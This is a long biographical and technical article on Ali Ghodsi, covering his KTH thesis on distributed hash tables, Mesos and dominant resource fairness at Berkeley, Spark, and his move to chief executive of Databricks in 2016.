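# Ali Ghodsi: from a KTH doctorate in distributed systems to chief executive of Databricks

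## Early career and the doctorate at KTH

Ali Ghodsi is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing large amounts of data and building artificial intelligence with it. He was born in Iran in 1978 and grew up in Sweden, where he earned two degrees at Mid Sweden University and, in 2006, a doctorate at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He was an assistant professor at KTH in 2008 and 2009 before moving to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting scholar. There he helped start Mesos, a system for sharing large groups of computers, and Spark, a system for processing data on them. He co-founded Databricks in 2013 to build a business on Spark, ran its engineering at first, and became chief executive in January 2016.

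Nearly all of this work concerns distributed systems, in which a set of computers cooperate over a network to provide one service. For example, someone opening a web mailbox sees a single mailbox even if hundreds of machines hold the mail. Each computer is called a node, and nodes that sit together in a data centre and share work form a cluster.

Engineers build distributed systems because one machine is too small or too slow for the job, but using more machines leads to more breakdowns. If a single computer fails about once in a thousand days, a system of a thousand such computers has a failure roughly every day. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep the service running despite these failures, usually by keeping several copies of everything. This is hard because no node has complete and current information about the others. When a node stops answering, it may have crashed or the network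 may be slow, and the other nodes cannot determine which.

Much of the software in Ghodsi's career is also open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change its code.

### Education

Ghodsi told Goldman Sachs in a 2021 interview that his family fled Iran around 1984 because his parents belonged to an opposition group. He also said he started programming in second or third grade on a broken Commodore 64 home computer. He earned a master's degree in computer engineering and an MBA in logistics and strategic marketing at Mid Sweden University, in 2002 or 2003 depending on the account.

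Ghodsi did his doctorate at KTH, where his adviser was Seif Haridi, a professor of computer science. He did part of the work at SICS, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, which also issued his thesis in its dissertation series. The thesis, *Distributed k-ary System* (2006), presents algorithms for distributed hash tables.

### How a distributed hash table finds a key

A hash table stores values under keys, as a phone book stores numbers under names. A distributed hash table, or DHT, spreads the pairs over many nodes and lets any node find the value for any key. It does this without a central directory, which would have to handle every request and would stop the service if it failed. The idea was still new when Ghodsi took it up. *An overview of the Distributed K-ary System* (Welke, 2007), a student seminar paper from Freiburg, dates the first academic papers on DHTs to 2001. Chord,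 the starting point for Ghodsi's thesis, was one of the systems in those papers.

The whole numbers from 0 to N − 1 are arranged clockwise in a ring, and each node has one of them as its identifier. A hash function, a fixed formula that all nodes share, turns each key into a number on the same ring. The node responsible for a key is the first one at or after the key's number, going clockwise. For example, in a ring of 16 numbers with nodes only at 0, 3, 6, 10, 11, 14 and 15, a file whose name hashes to 13 belongs to node 14.

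Now suppose node 0 has to find that file. It could pass the request to its neighbour, which passes it to the next, and so on, but in a ring of a million nodes that would take half a million steps on average. So each node also keeps a routing table, a short list of other nodes at increasing distances. Node 0 divides the ring in half and lists the first node in the far half, node 10. It then divides the near half in two and lists the first node in the further part, node 6. Halving once more gives node 3. Node 10 does the same from its own position and lists nodes 3, 14 and 11.

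To look up 13, node 0 sends the request to node 10, the entry that gets closest to 13 without passing it. Node 10 sends it to node 11. The next node after 11 is 14, so node 11 forwards the request to node 14, which receives it after three hops and replies directly to node 0.

The rules forbid node 10 from sending the request straight to node 14, even though 14 is in its table and this would seem to save a step. Node 10 cannot tell whether another node sits at 13. If one does, 14 is the wrong address and the request would have to travel almost all the way round the ring again. Welke calls the forbidden move overshooting and notes that the ban can add one hop to the longest lookup.

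Halving is only one choice. A node can cut the ring into k parts at each level instead of two, and this is the "k-ary" of the title. With n nodes on a full ring, a lookup then needs at most log_k n hops. Each level costs k − 1 table entries, because the part that contains the node itself needs none, so the whole table has (k − 1) · log_k n. For a full ring of 4,096 nodes, the two formulas give these figures:

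| Base k | Most hops | Table entries per node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 16 | 3 | 45 |
| 64 | 2 | 126 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4,095 |

Going from base 2 to base 16 cuts the number of hops to a quarter and nearly quadruples the size of the table. Beyond base 16, further cuts in hops require much larger tables. Larger tables also take more work to maintain. In the Distributed k-ary System (DKS), the software in which Ghodsi and his colleagues implemented these ideas, a node keeps an open network connection to every node in its table, and any entry can go out of date.

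DKS uses ordinary messages to correct stale entries, whereas Chord nodes check their tables at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is using the system. Each message from a DKS node includes the part of the ring that the sender has listed for the recipient. If that is wrong, the recipient replies with a better address. Welke describes this "correction-on-use" as sufficient by itself, provided that lookups and insertions far outnumber the nodes joining, leaving or failing. Errors would linger on a quiet network where many nodes join and leave.

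### Keeping lookups consistent

A stale table entry usually causes only a delay. A disagreement about which node is responsible for a key is worse, and it is the dissertation's central problem.

When a new node joins the example ring at 13, it should take over the numbers 12 and 13 from node 14. For a moment after it sets itself up, however, nodes 11 and 14 still have their old records. A lookup for 12 that starts at node 13 ends there, since node 13 is responsible for that number. But a lookup for 12 that starts at node 0 travels through nodes 10 and 11 to node 14, which also accepts it. One user may therefore save a file on node 14 while another looks for it on node 13 and finds nothing. The same problem occurs in reverse when a node leaves.

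Ghodsi set out to guarantee that this cannot happen when nodes join and leave, and that routing never fails in the meantime. In his locking method, a node that wants to join or leave must first obtain its own lock and that of its successor, the next node on the ring, so that two neighbouring changes cannot overlap. While node 13 is joining, node 14 hands it the items for 12 and 13. If node 11 then relies on its old records and sends node 14 a lookup for 12, node 14 forwards it to node 13, so both lookups end there.

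Locks can cause deadlock. If every node on the ring tried to leave at once, each could take its own lock and then wait forever for its neighbour's. Computer scientists call this the dining philosophers problem, after a story in which philosophers round a table each pick up one fork and wait for the second. The textbook solution is to have one of them pick up the forks in the opposite order. Locks can also cause starvation, where one node keeps waiting because others always get in ahead of it. According to Ghodsi, earlier algorithms for consistent lookups suffered from starvation, did not work when nodes failed, or had no proof of correctness. His thesis contains proofs, including one that its locks cannot cause deadlock.

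### Reaching many nodes at once

Nodes can also use their routing tables to broadcast a message to the whole ring. On the example ring, node 0 sends the message to the three nodes in its table and assigns each a range to cover: node 3 covers 3 to 5, node 6 covers 6 to 9, and node 10 covers the rest. Node 10 forwards the message to nodes 11 and 14, and node 14 forwards it to node 15. The broadcast reaches the six other nodes in three rounds with six messages, and no node receives it twice.

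The broadcast reaches all n nodes in O(log n) time with O(n) messages, so doubling the number of nodes doubles the messages but adds only about one more round. Ghodsi wrote that previous algorithms sent redundant messages.

A node often needs to reach many other nodes but not all of them. A large file in a DHT may be stored as thousands of pieces under thousands of keys, and if the node that wants the file looks up each piece separately, it becomes a bottleneck. Ghodsi's bulk operation sends the whole list of keys at once and splits it up along the way. If node 0 wants the items at 11 and 14, two separate lookups take four messages, because both go through node 10. A bulk operation takes three, one to node 10 and one from there to each target. The saving grows with the list. However long the list is, no node sends more than O(log n) messages, and all the targets receive theirs in O(log n)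 time. The same operation can fetch every key within a given range, which ordinary hash tables do badly.

### Where to put the copies

To survive failures a DHT must store each item several times. Chord, and DKS in its first version, put the copies on the nodes that follow the responsible one. Ghodsi proposed symmetric replication instead, in which arithmetic alone fixes the places. With N numbers on the ring and f copies of each item, copy number x of an item with identifier i goes to

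r(i, x) = i + (x − 1) · N/f (mod N), for x = 1, 2, …, f.

Here "mod N" means counting restarts at 0 after N − 1. With N = 16 and f = 4, the copies lie four apart. An item with identifier 5 goes to 5, 9, 13 and 1. On the original seven-node ring, nodes 6, 10, 14 and 3 are responsible for those numbers. The scheme is symmetric because an item with identifier 9 yields the same four numbers.

Symmetric replication lets any node compute on its own where all the copies are, so it can send out several lookups at the same time and use whichever answer arrives first. Earlier systems could run lookups in parallel only if the requesting node contacted every node along the route itself, which was less efficient. Symmetric replication also reduces the number of messages needed when nodes join or leave. When copies are stored on successive nodes, one arrival changes what several neighbours should store.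 Under symmetric replication, a joining node gets everything it needs from its successor, so the number of messages stays constant, whereas Ghodsi wrote that other schemes need at least log(f) messages.

The formula spaces identifiers evenly, but the machines may be spread less evenly. If the gap between two neighbouring machines is wider than N/f, some items will have two copies on the same machine, and one crash will destroy both.

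### When nodes fail without warning

All this works best when a departing node follows the procedure. An item survives up to f − 1 simultaneous crashes if its copies are on separate machines, but Welke describes this as a safety mechanism and advises against nodes leaving unannounced.

The guarantee of consistent lookups weakens the most. A crashed node cannot hand over its items or release its locks, so the other nodes have to treat a node that stops responding as crashed, even though it may still be running. If nodes 11 and 15 both lose contact with node 14 while it is still running, node 15 takes over node 14's numbers and both nodes answer lookups for the same keys. The algorithms can keep running and repair the ring afterwards, but until then two lookups for the same key may return different results.

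Broadcast has a similar weakness. Each node is responsible for part of the ring, so if node 10 crashes just after receiving the message, nodes 11, 14 and 15 never get it. To handle such crashes, Ghodsi used bulk operations to build a more robust version, which he called "pseudo-reliable" broadcast.

### Whose system it was

DKS was a group effort, and much of its basic design was in place before Ghodsi finished his dissertation in 2006. In *Keso*, Amnefelt and Svenningsson (2004) designed a file system on top of DKS that needed no dedicated file servers. In *Designs and analyses in structured peer-to-peer systems*, El-Ansary (2005) presented the principle of k-ary search and argued that most existing DHTs were instances of it. Ghodsi's contribution therefore lies more in the algorithms above and in the proofs than in the basic design.

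Welke thought the thesis explained very well why each idea was there, since it often starts from a naive algorithm and refines it, but this meant a reader could not always tell which version was final. He also noted that Ghodsi mentioned a practical problem without offering a solution. Firewalls and address translation, which lets several computers share one internet address, can prevent two nodes from connecting directly.

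### Peerialism and the post at KTH

That gap matters on home broadband, where such barriers are common. Peerialism, the company Ghodsi co-founded in Stockholm, served the broadband market with a peer-to-peer system for transferring data, in which users' computers pass data to each other to reduce the load on a central server. KTH's *Sweden’s most promising technology companies* describes Peerialism's customers as television companies and broadband operators that wanted to send video over the internet more efficiently, and reports that the SIME Awards ranked the company seventh among the most promising internet companies in the Nordic region.

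Ghodsi was an assistant professor at KTH in 2008 and 2009, his last academic post in Sweden. He then stayed in research rather than moving into business, and at Berkeley his focus shifted from nodes spread across the internet to nodes within a single data centre.

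## Mesos and the fair sharing of computer clusters at Berkeley

Ghodsi went to Berkeley in 2009 to work with Ion Stoica, a professor of computer science and one of the designers of Chord. He planned to return to Sweden after a year. His other collaborators included Scott Shenker, also a professor, and three graduate students, Matei Zaharia, Benjamin Hindman and Andy Konwinski.

The group worked in the RAD Lab, which Stoica, Shenker and four other professors had founded around the start of 2006. According to Campus Technology's *Internet Innovation Is RAD* (2006), the founders wanted small groups, or even individuals, to be able to build internet services that at the time required a large organisation. Sun Microsystems, Microsoft and Google each gave about $500,000 a year. In Gradient Flow's *Building the next-generation big data analytics stack*, the computer scientist Michael Franklin describes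 the RAD Lab as a five-year project that put systems researchers next to machine learning researchers. Its successor, the AMPLab, which Franklin co-directed, officially opened in 2011. Later accounts sometimes merge the two labs. Fortune (2025), for example, says Spark began at the AMPLab in 2009.

Ghodsi joined Mesos early but did not start it. Stoica told Lorica (2014), in *Apache Spark’s journey from academia to industry*, that it began as a project in a class he taught in spring 2009. The first paper on the system, then named Nexus, was *A Common Substrate for Cluster Computing* (2009), by Hindman, Konwinski, Zaharia and Stoica. That paper already contained an early form of the system's central mechanism. Ghodsi was a co-author by April 2010, when the group presented *Nexus* (2010), and he is the fourth of eight authors on the main paper, *Mesos* (2011).

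### Several frameworks on one cluster

Hadoop was the main open source system for processing very large data sets at the time. It cuts a file into blocks, stores them across a cluster and runs small programs, called tasks, on the machines that hold the blocks. To count the words in a million web pages, Hadoop runs "map" tasks that each count the words in a few pages and "reduce" tasks that add up the results. The tasks for one request make up a job, and software that runs jobs on a cluster, such as Hadoop, is called a framework.

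Facebook kept the logs from its web services on a 2,000-node Hadoop cluster, where the median job took 84 seconds and the median task 23. Only Hadoop jobs could run there. Some programs work better with MPI, a standard for programs whose parts constantly exchange messages. An engineer who wanted to use MPI on the same logs had to set up a second cluster and copy terabytes of data into it.

Companies could divide a cluster into fixed parts, one per framework, but then one part might sit idle while another had a queue. They could also give each framework a set of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real ones. The virtual machines took minutes to start, and sharing data between them was difficult.

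Even a company that used only Hadoop had reason to run several copies of it side by side. A single master program ran the whole cluster, and a bug in it could bring everything down. Hindman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that Yahoo and Facebook therefore ran versions of Hadoop that were six to ten months old, although newer ones were much better.

### Resource offers

Mesos divides scheduling between a master program and the frameworks. The master decides how much of the cluster each framework may have, and the framework's own scheduler chooses which machines to use and what to run on them. A single scheduler for all the frameworks would have to account for the needs of every one, including those not yet written.

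Hindman and colleagues give an example with one machine and two frameworks. The machine reports to the master that it has 4 CPUs and 4 GB of memory free. The master offers all of this to framework 1, whose scheduler replies with two tasks, one needing 2 CPUs and 1 GB and the other needing 1 CPU and 2 GB. The master passes the tasks to the machine, which starts them. That leaves 1 CPU and 1 GB, which the master can offer to framework 2.

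A framework can also refuse an offer, which lets it meet needs that Mesos has no information about. For example, Hadoop runs faster when a task is on the machine that stores its data, so its scheduler can refuse other machines for a few seconds while it waits for a better one. A framework that refuses an offer stays below its fair share, so it gets later offers sooner. To save time, a framework can give the master a simple filter, such as a list of the only machines it will accept. Mesos counts an offer as part of the framework's share until the reply arrives, and withdraws it if the reply takes too long.

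Mesos normally moves resources from one framework to another only when tasks finish, which is fast if tasks are short. In a cluster of 100 machines that each run four one-minute tasks, between six and seven tasks finish every second, so a new framework can get a tenth of the cluster in about six seconds. If long tasks fill the cluster, Mesos can kill some of them after a warning. Losing a task would ruin many MPI jobs, so each framework has a guaranteed allocation, and Mesos does not kill its tasks while it stays within that amount.

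### How well sharing worked

The main test ran four workloads on 96 rented machines. The first was a mix of Hadoop jobs modelled on Facebook's, and the second was a series of large Hadoop searches. The third ran machine learning on Spark, a new framework the group had built on Mesos, and the fourth ran MPI jobs through the queueing program Torque. The researchers first gave each workload its own 24 machines, then let all four share the 96 through Mesos.

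| Workload | Total job time, fixed parts (s) | Total job time, Mesos (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Hadoop mix | 7,235 | 6,319 | 1.14 |
| Large Hadoop jobs | 3,143 | 1,494 | 2.10 |
| Spark | 1,684 | 1,338 | 1.26 |
| Torque / MPI | 3,210 | 3,352 | 0.96 |

The large Hadoop jobs gained most because they nearly always had work waiting. At one point the Facebook mix and Spark were idle and Torque was using an eighth of the cluster, so the large jobs expanded to use the rest.

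The smallest jobs in the Facebook mix got slower, with one-task queries running at 0.84 times their earlier speed. Mesos gives freed resources to whichever framework is furthest below its share. When Hadoop already had more than a quarter of the cluster and other frameworks were waiting, even a new Hadoop job that needed only a few seconds of work had to wait. Torque's slight slowdown is harder to interpret. Its jobs waited an average of 12 seconds to get the 24 places they needed, but the researchers attributed the rest of the delay to slow machines.

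Another test measured how often tasks ran where their data was. Sixteen copies of Hadoop searched files spread over 93 machines. When each copy had a fixed group of five or six machines, 18% of map tasks ran on a machine that held their data. Under Mesos, with schedulers that waited up to five seconds for such a machine, 95% did, and jobs ran 1.7 times as fast.

The group tested how large a cluster the Mesos master could handle by emulating 50,000 nodes on 99 real machines. Starting a task and reporting its end added less than a second of overhead. The tasks only slept, so the result covers the master's bookkeeping but not how 50,000 working machines would perform.

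Mesos easily outperforms a cluster divided into fixed parts whenever one workload is idle, but a central scheduler with full information could sometimes do better than Mesos, for instance by packing tasks of different sizes more tightly. Under Mesos, a framework with large tasks may starve, because each small task that finishes frees too little space for it and another framework takes that space. The master can prevent this by not offering a machine's resources until enough of them are free.

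Konwinski (2012), in *Multi-agent Cluster Scheduling for Scalability and Flexibility*, compared Mesos with Omega, a design that Google was exploring. Mesos prevents conflicts by reserving resources for one framework at a time. Omega gives every scheduler a copy of the whole cluster's state and lets them all choose resources at once. If two choose the same resource, one has to try again. Omega's approach is more flexible, but in Konwinski's simulations it increased waiting time and used the cluster less fully.

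### Dominant resource fairness

Mesos lets each organisation supply its own rule for how much to offer each framework. The group built two such rules, a simple order of priority and dominant resource fairness (DRF). Ghodsi is the first author of the DRF paper, *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), which he wrote with Zaharia, Hindman, Konwinski, Shenker and Stoica.

Schedulers commonly divide a single resource by max-min fairness, which gives each user an equal share and divides whatever one user does not want among the others. If three users share a set of CPUs and one wants only 20% of them, the other two get 40% each. But jobs need both CPUs and memory, in proportions that vary from job to job.

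Hadoop avoided this difficulty by dividing each machine into a fixed number of slots and sharing the slots equally, regardless of what each task needed. Much of a machine stands idle if it has too few slots, but if it has too many, the tasks run out of memory and the machine spends its time moving data to and from disk.

DRF compares users by their dominant resource, the one they take the largest fraction of. It gives everyone the same fraction of their dominant resource, as far as their demands allow. Suppose a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. One task for A takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One task for B takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU.

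If A runs y tasks and B runs z, equal dominant shares mean that

2y/9 = z/3, so z = 2y/3.

The tasks use y + 3z = 3y CPUs, and there are 9, so y = 3 and z = 2. A gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, and B gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB. Each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Neither user can use the remaining 4 GB, since no CPU is free.

A scheduler can reach this result without solving equations by always giving the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. If A goes first, its share is 2/9 and B's is 0, so B is next and rises to 3/9. The next three tasks raise A to 4/9, B to 6/9 and A to 6/9, and all the CPUs are then in use.

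### Four tests of a fair rule

Ghodsi and colleagues judged rules for sharing by several properties. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give exact definitions of the four main ones:

- Sharing incentive: each of n users does at least as well as with 1/n of every resource. With half the cluster to itself, A could run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5 (counting fractions of tasks), against 3 and 2 under DRF.
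- Strategy-proofness: no user can do better by misreporting what a task needs, whatever the others report.
- Envy-freeness: no user would prefer another user's allocation. With B's 6 CPUs and 2 GB, A could run only half a task.
- Pareto efficiency: no other allocation would make one user better off without making another worse off.

A rule can look fair and still fail the first of these. One such rule adds up each user's percentages of all the resources and makes the totals equal. Suppose a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 GB, and one user needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB per task while another needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. The first user then gets 30 CPUs and 30 GB, or 43% of each, and would be better off with a separate cluster half the size.

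Strategy-proofness matters because people cheat. Ghodsi and his co-authors mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy perhaps 80% of the time. To reach that figure, some users ran programs that did nothing but loop. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for map and reduce tasks, users who ran short of map slots ran their map tasks in the reduce slots.

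Economists would more naturally use a market. Under competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, each user starts with an equal part of every resource and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. In the two-user case this uses all the CPUs and all the memory, which DRF does not. But B can gain from it by claiming that each task needs 2 GB instead of 1:

| Rule | Memory B claims per task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
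|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 1 GB (true) | 67% | 67% |
| DRF | 2 GB (false) | 67% | 67% |
| Equal incomes | 1 GB (true) | 91% | 55% |
| Equal incomes | 2 GB (false) | 80% | 60% |

The false claim raises demand for memory, so memory becomes more expensive and CPUs become cheaper. B spends mostly on CPUs, so it can now run 1.8 tasks instead of about 1.64. Half the memory B buys goes unused, and A can run fewer tasks. Under DRF, the same false claim would not change the allocation, because B's dominant resource is still CPUs and there is enough memory for both.

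The market can also give some users less when another user leaves, which matters in a data centre because jobs finish all the time. This cannot happen under DRF as long as everyone needs some of every resource. Adding machines can reduce someone's allocation even under DRF, however, and no rule that guarantees the sharing incentive and Pareto efficiency can prevent this.

### Where the guarantees weaken

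Parkes and his co-authors see DRF as a computing version of the egalitarian equivalent rule, which economists published in 1978. They credit Ghodsi's group with discovering how well that rule works when users need resources in fixed proportions. They considered the original proof of strategy-proofness too loose for cases in which some users do not need every resource, and supplied a stricter proof, which also shows that groups of users cannot gain by lying together.

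They also found that, with m resources, DRF can produce only about 1/m of the greatest possible total benefit to users. However, every rule that satisfies the sharing incentive, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness has the same weakness.

The more practical difficulty is that all these proofs allow fractions of tasks. A real task that needs 2 CPUs and 1 GB of memory cannot do half its work with 1 CPU and half a gigabyte. If two users each want to run one task and the cluster has room for only one, running one task leaves the other user envious, and running neither wastes the machines. So with indivisible tasks, no rule can always be both envy-free and Pareto efficient.

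Parkes and colleagues therefore allow envy up to one task, meaning that a user may envy another's allocation, but not after one task's worth of resources is removed from it. Their rule combines this property with Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive. It hands out tasks one at a time, each time keeping the largest share that anyone holds as small as possible. They also proved that no rule can combine all three properties with strategy-proofness. In a cluster that runs thousands of small tasks, envy over one task hardly matters, but it can matter a lot when a few large tasks fill the machines.

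Demands also change over time, but DRF considers only current ones, so a user who needed little yesterday gets no credit for it today. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* that fixed allocations in every round guarantee each user's entitlement and give users no reason to lie about their needs, but waste resources when those needs vary. They add that rules that shift resources between rounds can use them better, but are hard to design when users act strategically.

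Another problem arises when departments contain smaller teams. In the lecture *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters*, Stoica and Ghodsi (2018) described a cluster with two resources, in which analytics and development should each get half. Development consists of two teams, one using only the first resource and the other only the second, while analytics uses both. If the scheduler treats the teams as separate users with a quarter each, analytics gets two thirds of both resources and development gets one third. Stoica and Ghodsi said that Hadoop's DRF schedulers could leave resources unused or starve some users under such hierarchies. A later version, H-DRF, applies the guarantee at every level.

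### What became of DRF and Mesos

Despite these problems, DRF spread beyond Mesos. By 2018, according to Stoica and Ghodsi, it was the de facto scheduler in Hadoop, the system whose slots it was meant to improve on. The software company Hortonworks had a version in Hadoop's capacity scheduler, and its competitor Cloudera had one in the fair scheduler. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes its use in a scheduler for Kubernetes, a later open source system for running software on clusters. Researchers still adapt the rule to new settings, as in *Autonomous Dominant Resource Fairness for Blockchain Ecosystems* (2025).

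Mesos did well for some years. Twitter ran it on a cluster of roughly 10,000 nodes. In July 2013 the Apache Software Foundation (2013), a non-profit that oversees open source software, announced that Mesos had become one of its top-level projects. In April 2021 the maintainers voted on closing the project but reversed the decision within days, according to *Apache Mesos reaches end of life* (2021).

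The Mesos project closed in August 2025. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Mesos* page, it finished moving to the Attic, the foundation's archive for retired projects, that October. The foundation has no active releases of Mesos, but the developer Andreas Peters maintains a version called Clusterd and is looking for help with it.

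## Apache Spark, the founding of Databricks and the post of chief executive

Spark has outlasted Mesos, the system it first ran on. The Berkeley group built Spark partly to test whether a small framework designed for one kind of work could outperform a general one. Mesos already handled the communication between machines, so Hindman and colleagues needed only about 1,300 lines of code to write Spark.

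Spark's creators started from a problem in their own lab, where machine learning researchers' programs ran badly on Hadoop. These programs go over the same data many times, improving an answer a little with each pass. Hadoop treats each pass as a separate job, so it reads the data from disk again every time. Spark reads the data once and then keeps it in memory.

### Rebuilding lost data from a record

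*Spark* (Zaharia, Chowdhury et al., 2010), the first paper on the system, uses the term "resilient distributed dataset" for a collection of data that Spark manages in this way. Suppose an engineer wants to study the errors in a huge log file. The engineer's program tells Spark to pick out the lines that contain the word "ERROR" and keep them in memory. Spark does nothing until the engineer asks for a result, such as the number of these lines. Each machine then reads its part of the file, counts the matching lines and keeps them in memory, so it can answer the next question about the errors without going back to the disk.

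A machine that crashes loses whatever was in its memory. Ghodsi's hash tables stored several copies of everything to guard against this, but extra copies use a lot of memory, which is expensive. Spark instead records which part of the file each piece of data came from and which operations produced it. After a crash, other machines reread those parts of the file and repeat the operations.

The record stays short because a program can only make a new dataset by applying an operation to a whole existing one, and cannot change single items. Spark is therefore good at analysing large amounts of data but unsuitable for tasks such as keeping a bank's account records, where every payment changes one or two entries.

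When memory runs short, Spark uses the same record to recompute the pieces that do not fit whenever a program needs them, so the program runs more slowly but still finishes.

### The test against Hadoop

The group compared the two systems on logistic regression, a method that looks for a line separating two sets of points, such as spam and ordinary email. Each point x has a label y, which is 1 for one set and −1 for the other, and a list of numbers w describes the line. The program starts with a random w, and on each pass it replaces w with

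w − Σ (1/(1 + e^(−y w·x)) − 1) · y · x,

where the sum runs over all the points. A point far on the correct side of the line adds almost nothing to the sum. A point on the wrong side pushes w in the direction that would correct the mistake. The arithmetic is quick, so a program that has to load the data for every pass spends most of its time loading.

Hindman and colleagues used a 29 GB file and 20 rented machines. On Hadoop each pass took 127 seconds on average. On Spark the first pass took 174 seconds and each later one about 6. These averages give the following totals:

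| Passes | Hadoop (s) | Spark (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 174 |
| 2 | 254 | 180 |
| 10 | 1,270 | 228 |
| 30 | 3,810 | 348 |

Spark was slower on the first pass because its code for reading text was slower, but it was ahead after two passes. The conditions suited Spark well because the file fitted easily in the 20 machines' combined 300 GB of memory.

Zaharia and colleagues also crashed a machine during a ten-pass run, which added 50 seconds, or 21%, on average. In another test they loaded 39 GB of Wikipedia onto 15 machines and searched it interactively. The first query took about 35 seconds, about as long as on Hadoop, and later ones took half a second to a second.

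This early version of Spark could not replace Hadoop for everything. Hadoop's reduce tasks can combine results on many machines at once, whereas Spark could only collect them in a single program. Later versions removed this limit.

### Who created Spark

Databricks' short biography, *Ali Ghodsi*, describes its chief executive as one of Spark's creators. The research papers support a more modest description. Zaharia, Mosharaf Chowdhury, Franklin, Shenker and Stoica wrote the 2010 paper, in which they thank Ghodsi for his feedback. *Resilient Distributed Datasets* (Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2012), a fuller account that won a best paper award, does not list Ghodsi among its nine authors.

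Ghodsi's strongest claim to a role in Spark from those years is the main Mesos paper, which he co-wrote and which describes Spark as the group's own work. He also co-wrote two papers about Spark published after Databricks was founded. He is tenth of eleven authors on the 2015 paper about Spark SQL and eleventh of fourteen on the 2016 overview *Apache Spark*, by Zaharia, Xin and colleagues.

Zaharia started Spark, and the central idea belongs to him and his co-authors on the first two papers. Ghodsi worked alongside them, commented on their first draft and helped build the system on which Spark ran. He then ran engineering at Databricks, the company that did most to develop Spark. "Co-creator" is fair if it means a member of the group that produced Spark, but misleading if it suggests that he designed the original system. Author lists can miss code and advice, but even the company's biography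 connects his research with Mesos and Hadoop, not with Spark.

Spark SQL, released in May 2014, made the system usable for people who work with databases by supporting SQL, the standard language for database queries. Ordinary Spark runs functions that a programmer supplies but cannot analyse what they do, so it can do little to speed them up. In *Spark SQL*, Armbrust, Xin and colleagues describe how they added tables with named columns and a component called Catalyst, which works out an efficient way to run each query. To count the users under 21, for example, Spark SQL can read only the column of ages. For work that SQL can express, Spark SQL was up to ten times as fast as simple Spark code.

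### Seven founders

The founders of Databricks were Ghodsi, Stoica, Zaharia, Konwinski, Reynold Xin, Patrick Wendell and Arsalan Tavakoli-Shiraji. According to Fortune, they met as researchers at Berkeley. Ghodsi's doctorate is from KTH, and Stoica's is from Carnegie Mellon, according to The Org's *Ion Stoica*, so some accounts are wrong to say that all seven had Berkeley doctorates.

The founders had seen how Google, Facebook and Twitter used their data and thought that most other companies were far behind. Spark alone was not closing that gap. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Lessons from a Large Founding Team* (2024), Ghodsi recalled that companies saw Hadoop as the safe choice and that Spark struggled against it for years.

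The group wanted to start small and hoped to raise $200,000. According to Mathews (2023, *Databricks had one of the worst pitch decks Ben Horowitz has ever*), Shenker knew Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and had recommended Zaharia to him. Some of the founders doubted Horowitz because he was not a programmer. Horowitz thought their presentation was terrible but offered $14 million, and they accepted at once. He later said he would have invested even without a plan from them.

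Ghodsi told Goldman Sachs that the founders decided against naming the company after Spark because they expected to replace Spark with something better one day. They divided the shares unequally, according to what each had contributed so far. Ghodsi now thinks this was a mistake, because nearly all the work was still ahead of them and unequal shares can cause resentment.

Stoica became the first chief executive. Ghodsi's first title varies between sources. It is vice president of engineering and product in the company's 2016 announcement, vice president of engineering and product management in the company's biography of him, and president of engineering in some other accounts.

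Ghodsi also kept a connection with Berkeley as a part-time adjunct professor. DataIQ's *Ali Ghodsi* lists six years as a visiting scholar and six as an adjunct professor, but it also lists five years as an assistant professor at KTH, where other accounts give two, so its figures may be unreliable. The company's biography also lists a seat on the board of the RISELab, the successor to the AMPLab. He was still doing some teaching in 2018, when he gave a lecture with Stoica on sharing data centres, but there is little public detail about his duties.

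### Popular software and flat sales

Vendors of competing systems told customers that Spark worked only if the machines had enough memory for all the data, or that it was good only for machine learning. The memory claim was false even for the 2010 design, but according to Ghodsi, reporters and conference speakers kept repeating it. In 2014 the founders used Spark to set a world record for sorting data. They also sorted a petabyte (a million gigabytes) on machines with less than a petabyte of memory in total. The press reported these results, and Spark soon became popular.

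The company made very little money from this. The founders did not want to hire salespeople and expected programmers to find the product on the website, like it and pay by credit card. In 2015 they committed fully to this plan, which they called Zero Touch. Revenue then stopped growing for two quarters and came to about $1.5 million for the year. Ghodsi told the audience at Stanford that the founders kept showing investors charts of downloads until the investors asked to see revenue instead. He began to think that he and his colleagues were good academics who could not run a business.

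On 11 January 2016 Databricks made Ghodsi chief executive. Stoica became executive chairman, Wendell took over engineering, and Ron Gabrisko joined as head of worldwide sales. In the company's announcement, published by BigDATAwire as *Databricks Announces Changes in Leadership Team* (2016), Stoica said that Databricks was at "an inflection point" and that Ghodsi would help it win large companies as customers. The company also said it had gained more than 200 paying customers since June 2015.

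The announcement gave rapid growth as the reason for the change. Interest in Spark was growing rapidly, but sales hardly were. The year's revenue averaged only about $7,500 per customer across 200 customers.

Outside observers saw other motives. The analyst Doug Henschen, in Constellation Research's *Databricks Shuffles Top Management Team As Apache Spark Surges* (2016), thought that IBM and the Hadoop vendor Cloudera were investing so heavily in Spark that they might overshadow Databricks. He thought Gabrisko had experience that the founders lacked. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks could be headed for an IPO amid leadership changes* (2016) covered speculation that the company was preparing to go public, though it was still private ten years later.

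### What Ghodsi changed

Ghodsi said the company changed direction in two ways after the bad year, and that getting both right took almost two years. It hired many experienced salespeople, the kind the founders had said they did not like, and it built something customers could not get for free.

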